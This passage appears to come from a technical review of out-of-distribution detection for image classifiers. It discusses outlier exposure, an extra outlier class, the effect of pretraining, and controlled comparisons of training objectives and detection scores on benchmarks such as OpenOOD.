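Wang and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to overlap between the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers. They searched the ID and auxiliary images for the nearest neighbours of test outliers. These came from the auxiliary set on the small benchmarks, but not consistently on the large ones. AUROC also fell as the distance between auxiliary and test outliers grew, by both distance measures they used.

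One experiment comes closer to a direct test than those correlations do. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 300,000 images with YFCC15M on the small benchmark, outlier exposure no longer matched its earlier results. The ID training images stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of auxiliary outliers matters. Overlap may not be the only reason, though, because the two collections also differ in other ways.

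What the added loss teaches can also explain the results for birds, cars and aircraft. A network can separate birds from photographs of kitchens without learning anything about plumage. Because an unseen species differs from the known ones in details like plumage, the kitchen photographs are of little use as example outliers. The added loss may even lead the network to use capacity on a distinction that the test never requires.

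### The cost under covariate shift

Li and colleagues tested whether outlier exposure harms the classifier. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using images from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers and α = 0.5. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unseen classes but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outlier images.

Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell on the CIFAR-10 test set, and by over 10% on STL-10, CINIC-10 and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which they used to represent known classes with a changed appearance. They argue that training a network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images also makes it uncertain about unusual pictures of known classes.

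The choice of outliers may have made this worse. STL-10, CINIC-10 and the auxiliary set all contain pictures taken from ImageNet. The network may have partly learned to recognize outliers by the look of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and then applied this to ImageNet photographs of cats. That wouldn't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance with a measure that combines detection and classification. It counts an image as handled correctly if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, or if the detector flags it and the classifier would have got it wrong. With MSP, the rate averaged over thresholds was 66.1% for cross-entropy and 62.3% for outlier exposure with YFCC15M.

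Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on the application. If a hospital would rather have a person look at every scan from a new machine, it is useful for the classifier to be uncertain about those scans. Outlier exposure can be a poor choice if the hospital wants the classifier to keep working on them.

### A class for "none of these"

With outlier exposure, a classifier of cats and dogs must still divide all its probability between those two classes when given an aeroplane. The alternative is to add a class K + 1, label all the auxiliary outliers with it, and train with ordinary cross-entropy. The probability of the extra class is the outlier score. An ambiguous pet can then get probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for cat, dog and outlier, while an aeroplane gets 0, 0 and 1, so the output distinguishes uncertainty about the label from unfamiliarity.

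The extra class also has a clear meaning at the optimum. If half of the training images are ID with density p(x) and the other half are auxiliary outliers with density a(x), the best possible network gives the extra class a probability of

a(x) / [a(x) + p(x)]

This ranks inputs by the ratio a/p. The ideal detector replaces a with the density of the real outliers, so performance depends on how well the examples represent those outliers.

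Suppose the known class follows N(0, 1) and the auxiliary outliers follow N(4, 1). The log of the ratio of the outlier density to the known-class density is then 4x − 8. At x = 0, the centre of the known class, the extra class gets a probability of 0.0003. At x = −4, as far from the known class as the auxiliary outliers but on the other side, it gets about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The detector therefore rates a very unusual input as more familiar than a typical one.

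Li and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and then showed it the remaining classes. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably detect classes closer to the known ones, such as hamsters and mice.

The test used only two classes of outliers, and training on a larger, more varied set would surely have caught more. The test is convincing about narrow examples but weak evidence against the approach in general. Li and colleagues call an extra class the most natural way to fix the mismatch between classification and detection, but they object that users often can't collect representative examples because each new outlier is different, as in autonomous driving.

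### How much broad pretraining covers

Pretraining on a large, varied dataset avoids having to guess the outliers in advance. It gives the encoder features for many things that a user might later need to detect, rather than fixing a boundary between the known classes and one set of example outliers. Li and colleagues, who doubt most remedies, agree that extensive pretraining generally improves detection.

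Benchmarks may exaggerate the benefit, however. Among the 54 ImageNet models that Li and colleagues compared, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC against ImageNet-OOD but nearly the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already learned from labelled examples of the supposedly unseen classes. This is close to outlier exposure with the test outliers, although the final classifier had no output for their classes.

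For DINOv2, the overlap is harder to judge. It could distinguish chest X-rays, which were probably absent from its pretraining data, from colon slides. That is encouraging, but the test is easy because the two look so different.

Overlap with pretraining data isn't necessarily a flaw in the evaluation. If a deployed classifier will mostly receive photographs of ordinary objects, pretraining will have covered those too, and the benchmark result should carry over. The result is a much worse guide to performance on images of a rare disease or from a new kind of sensor. Even on common benchmarks, coverage is far from complete. With the largest DINOv2 network that Li and colleagues tested, MSP accepted 48% of the images in Textures at the threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet.

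## Controlled comparisons of training objectives

Papers that report large gains for losses such as CIDER and PALM often compare them with cross-entropy models that also differ in training length or detection score. Comparisons that keep more of the setup the same find smaller differences, and cross-entropy often does best.

Genç and colleagues compared cross-entropy, triplet loss, the prototype loss GCPL and average precision loss as training objectives for a ResNet-18, using OpenOOD's datasets and splits. Average precision loss comes from work on ranking and object detection.

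### Average precision loss

Average precision loss treats each class as a separate ranking problem. For the class "cat", it ranks all the images in a batch by their cat score. Let r(i) be the rank of cat image i among all the images, and c(i) its rank among the cats alone. With n cats in the batch, the loss for this class is

L = 1 − (1/n) × sum over i of c(i)/r(i)

Suppose the ranking is cat, dog, cat, dog, dog. The two cats have ratios of 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83, so the loss is 0.17. The loss is zero when every cat ranks above every dog. The total loss is the sum of the losses for each class.

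A small change in a score usually doesn't change the ranking, so the gradient of the exact loss is zero almost everywhere. Genç and colleagues therefore replace the gradient with an update based on the ranking errors.

Cross-entropy compares the scores of different classes for one image, while average precision loss compares the scores of different images for one class. Suppose a cat picture has logits of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and a dog picture has logits of 100 for "cat" and 104 for "dog". Both have a cross-entropy loss of only 0.018. But the dog picture has the higher cat score, so the average precision loss for "cat" is 0.5. Average precision loss therefore constrains the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not.

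### Four objectives on one benchmark

Genç and colleagues used the same optimiser, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs for all four objectives on each dataset. They tuned the learning rate and the settings of each loss for accuracy on ID validation images. The table lists accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in that order, as percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
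|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95 / 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 / 80.94 / 80.46 | 86.66 / 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype loss | 95.06 / 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 / 79.95 / 79.85 | 86.07 / 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet loss | 93.56 / 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 / 76.95 / 80.50 | 68.12 / 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Average precision loss | 94.93 / 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 / 79.32 / 77.68 | 86.71 / 82.47 / 90.54 |

Triplet and average precision loss perform slightly better than the other losses on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy is best on near-OOD images, but the far-OOD results for cross-entropy, prototype and triplet loss are too close to rank, given standard deviations of 0.75 to 1.42 points between runs.

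Cross-entropy's lead is clearest on ImageNet-200, where prototype loss is 2.8 points behind on near-OOD images. The standard deviations there are below 0.2 points, so random variation between training runs can't explain the gap.

Triplet loss did much worse, and its classifier was also poor. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form with many classes. In a random batch of 256 images from 200 equally common classes, about 28% of the images have no other image of their class to serve as a positive example. The poor result may therefore be due more to this way of training with triplets than to the use of distances between examples in general.

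### What the choice of scores leaves open

Genç and colleagues used a distance score only for the triplet networks. They scored networks trained with the other three objectives by their softmax outputs, using entropy for cross-entropy and average precision loss, and either entropy or maximum softmax probability (MSP) for prototype loss. They chose between entropy and MSP using validation outliers, not the test data.

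This is a weak test of compact prototypes, because softmax scores can miss an input that lies far from every prototype. The centre term also had a weight of only 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the other two datasets. At 0.001, an image five units from its prototype adds 0.025 to the loss. Such a small term can still matter late in training, when the cross-entropy gradient is tiny, but Genç and colleagues didn't measure how compact the classes became. They also chose the weight for accuracy, and a different weight might have been better for detection.

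Average precision loss may also have been evaluated with an unsuitable score, entropy. The loss trains the overall level of the logits, which the maximum logit would have reflected but entropy does not.

The triplet networks' small lead on CIFAR-10 could come from their OOD score rather than their training objective. Zhang and colleagues trained cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 for OpenOOD v1.5, and with KNN these networks had a higher near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC than any of the four pairings. They were trained separately from the networks in the four pairings, but have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy. Replacing MSP with KNN raised their near-OOD AUROC by 2.6 points, while the four objectives differed by at most 1.0 point.

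Genç and colleagues defend separate scores by arguing that a common detector would need further modelling assumptions. This is true of a detector that needs class probabilities from a triplet network, but a nearest-neighbour score needs only activations, which all four networks have. The study also does not report FPR95, so an objective could have reduced the worst errors without much effect on the reported AUROC.

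The study supports the conclusion that, on a ResNet-18 with simple scores, switching from cross-entropy to one of these three losses brings little or no benefit, with worse results on the largest of the three datasets.

### Training methods and post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 covers more specialised training methods. Its near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC results, shown in the next table, differ sharply between small and large datasets. ASH is a post-hoc method that prunes and rescales activations before computing the energy score.

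| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Cross-entropy, KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| Cross-entropy, ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% / 96.7% | 74.6% / 91.5% |
| CIDER | 90.7% / 94.7% | 69.0% / 92.2% |
| Adversarial reciprocal points | 87.4% / 89.3% | 76.3% / 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm and RotPred both beat every post-hoc detector that Zhang and colleagues tested on the cross-entropy networks. RotPred trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated as well as to classify it. On ImageNet-1K, ASH applied to a cross-entropy network gave the best results.

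Even on small datasets, the advantage of specialized training depends on the outliers. When trained on CIFAR-100, RotPred had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4%, compared with 81.1% for the maximum logit of a cross-entropy network. Training with reciprocal points reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 70.7%, although most training methods reduced it by less than one percentage point.

The ImageNet-1K comparison probably understates what the training methods can do. Where no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one already trained with cross-entropy for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. A loss meant to shape the activations from the start of training may have little effect under those conditions. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that complicated training methods may need larger models or longer training on large datasets.

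The CIFAR comparison isn't fully controlled either, because it uses each method's official settings where possible. *OpenOOD* (2022), an earlier version of the benchmark, concluded that methods requiring training generally do not outperform post-hoc ones, but noted that the two can be combined.

Outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its auxiliary outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure had a higher near-OOD AUROC than MSP (84.8% vs. 83.3%) but a lower far-OOD AUROC (89.0% vs. 90.1%).

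### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

If higher accuracy on the known classes improves detection, a new loss could improve detection by training a better classifier. According to Krumpl and colleagues, *Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) found a significant correlation between accuracy on the known classes and the ability to recognise unknown ones. A later study of many pretrained networks found a similar correlation with MSP as the score. But these studies compared different architectures, so larger or better-designed networks might have improved accuracy and detection separately.

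Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the architecture and training data fixed. Across their 56 networks, detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. They describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but on average the second part looks closer to a plateau.

Most networks in the rising part were trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. This training often lowers accuracy, so the correlation there may reflect the effects of adversarial training more than accuracy.

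ReAct's detection performance fell sharply on the more accurate networks, while several other detectors barely declined. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as MixUp and CutMix, train on blended images. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation narrows the range of the maximum logits and increases the overlap between ID and OOD inputs.

Accuracy can also affect AUROC directly. If a is the share of ID images that the network classifies correctly, then

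AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect)

where the two terms on the right compare outliers with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues measured averages of 90.7% and 67.7%. Raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would therefore add 0.9 points to the AUROC even if both terms stayed the same. For KNN, the two figures are 89.1% and 84.0%, and the same change in accuracy would add only 0.2 points.

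On ImageNet-200, triplet networks were 18.5 points less accurate than cross-entropy networks. If their distance score behaved like KNN in the ResNet-50 tests, the extra misclassified images would lower AUROC by roughly one point. The actual near-OOD gap was 9.1 points, so their activations or distance score must have been worse in other ways.

Two further results weaken the link between accuracy and detection. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers that were about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, and found no clear advantage in detection. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the study of outlier exposure by Wang and colleagues found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection on large datasets. Accuracy is still worth reporting because a very inaccurate network is usually a bad detector, but a gain of a point or two is a poor reason to expect better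 detection.

### Which scores suit which networks

Which detection score works best for a network depends on how training has arranged its activations. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet. The networks were either convolutional (VGG-13) and trained from scratch, or vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

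Their three training methods are all variants of cross-entropy:

- **ConfidNet** adds a separate output that estimates the classifier's confidence.
- **DeVries**, named after its first author, mixes the true label into the network's prediction during training.
- **Deep Gamblers** gives the network an option to abstain, with a reward set in advance.

None of the training methods in the study uses a prototype or contrastive loss, and the study ranks scores within each method, so it can't establish whether such losses beat cross-entropy. It does show how much a comparison may depend on the choice of score.

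The study measures detection mainly by AURC and AUGRC, two averages over all thresholds. AUGRC averages the share of inputs that a detector accepts although they are errors, and it counts outliers as errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave misclassified ID images out of the OOD tests, so with a share f of outliers,

AUGRC = f(1 − f)(1 − AUROC) + f²/2

For a given network and test set, f is fixed, and AUGRC puts the scores in the same order as AUROC.

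The outlier datasets were sorted into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's activations. The table lists scores that often ranked among the best in each group.

| Outliers | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, ViM residual, ViM |

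CTM is a prototype score, the cosine between an input's activations and a class mean. fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide adjusts the energy score by similarity to nearby training activations. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training activations can reproduce an input. pNML measures how easily the last layer could be refitted to give the input any label.

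Prototype and boundary scores did better on networks with stronger neural collapse. The VGG-13 networks were strongly collapsed and the transformers only weakly. If all cats have activations near (2, 0), an outlier at (2, 2) has a cosine of 0.71 with the class mean and is easy to flag. If the cats instead spread from (2, −2) to (2, 2), those at either end have the same cosine as the outlier, so a prototype describes the class poorly.

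Across pairs of networks, differences in eight measures of collapse correlated with differences in the ranking of scores (0.37 to 0.70), even after controlling for ID performance. This is good evidence of an association, but the study didn't vary collapse independently of other factors. The transformers also differ from VGG-13 in pretraining, so architecture may not explain their different rankings.

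Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the measures of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18. The best score on each shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between CTM, the strongest single choice, and the best available score. Much of this gain comes from picking the best of about eight scores once the results are known. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was 36% on near and mid outliers and 65% on far ones. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor.

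### Crossing every objective with every score

To isolate the effect of a training objective, a study must apply the same set of detection scores to every network. Suppose a network trained with loss A has an AUROC of 88% with MSP and 91% with KNN, while one trained with loss B has 86% and 89%. Loss A is two points better with either score, but a study that pairs A with MSP and B with KNN will find B one point ahead.

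The same training method can also improve detection with one score and worsen it with another. Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of augmentations and scores. On ImageNet-200, the RegMixup augmentation raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% with MSP but lowered it from 82.4% to 79.4% with ASH. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the interaction between network and detector accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either factor did alone. A single average per objective would hide these differences, so the study should report results for every combination of objective and score.

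The grid needs little extra training, because every post-hoc score can use the same trained network. Genç and colleagues trained 60 networks, and anyone with those networks could compute KNN, Mahalanobis and other distance scores without further training. Scores that need logits would also require training a linear layer on each network's frozen activations. All the scores should be computed from comparable layers. In the existing study, the triplet networks produced vectors with between 32 and 512 entries, depending on the dataset, and the prototype networks produced vectors with 64 or 128.

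Equal tuning means giving each objective the same number of trials and the same validation data, and deciding in advance whether to tune for accuracy or for detection. If the weight on a centre loss is chosen for accuracy, it may be too small to test the effect of compactness on detection. If one loss is tuned with validation outliers, the others should be too.

Comparisons should also control for augmentation. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC with ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%, a larger change than many papers claim for a new loss. The code for each score should also be identical. OpenOOD v1.5 ranks the GRAM detector among the weakest on ImageNet-1K, while Krumpl and colleagues, who used an implementation closer to the original, rank it second on average across their networks. The two studies also used different outliers and networks, but the implementation is an obvious possible cause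 of the disagreement.

Accuracy is harder to match, because a loss may improve detection partly by improving classification. One option is to compare networks at the same accuracy as well as at the end of training. Reporting AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images would also show how much of a gain comes from fewer classification errors.

Genç and colleagues left out objectives that need special augmentations or large batches, which excludes most contrastive losses. Including them fairly would require training cross-entropy with the same views, batch size and number of epochs. It would also require a second comparison that uses the best recipe for each loss, since settings that suit a contrastive loss may be bad for cross-entropy.
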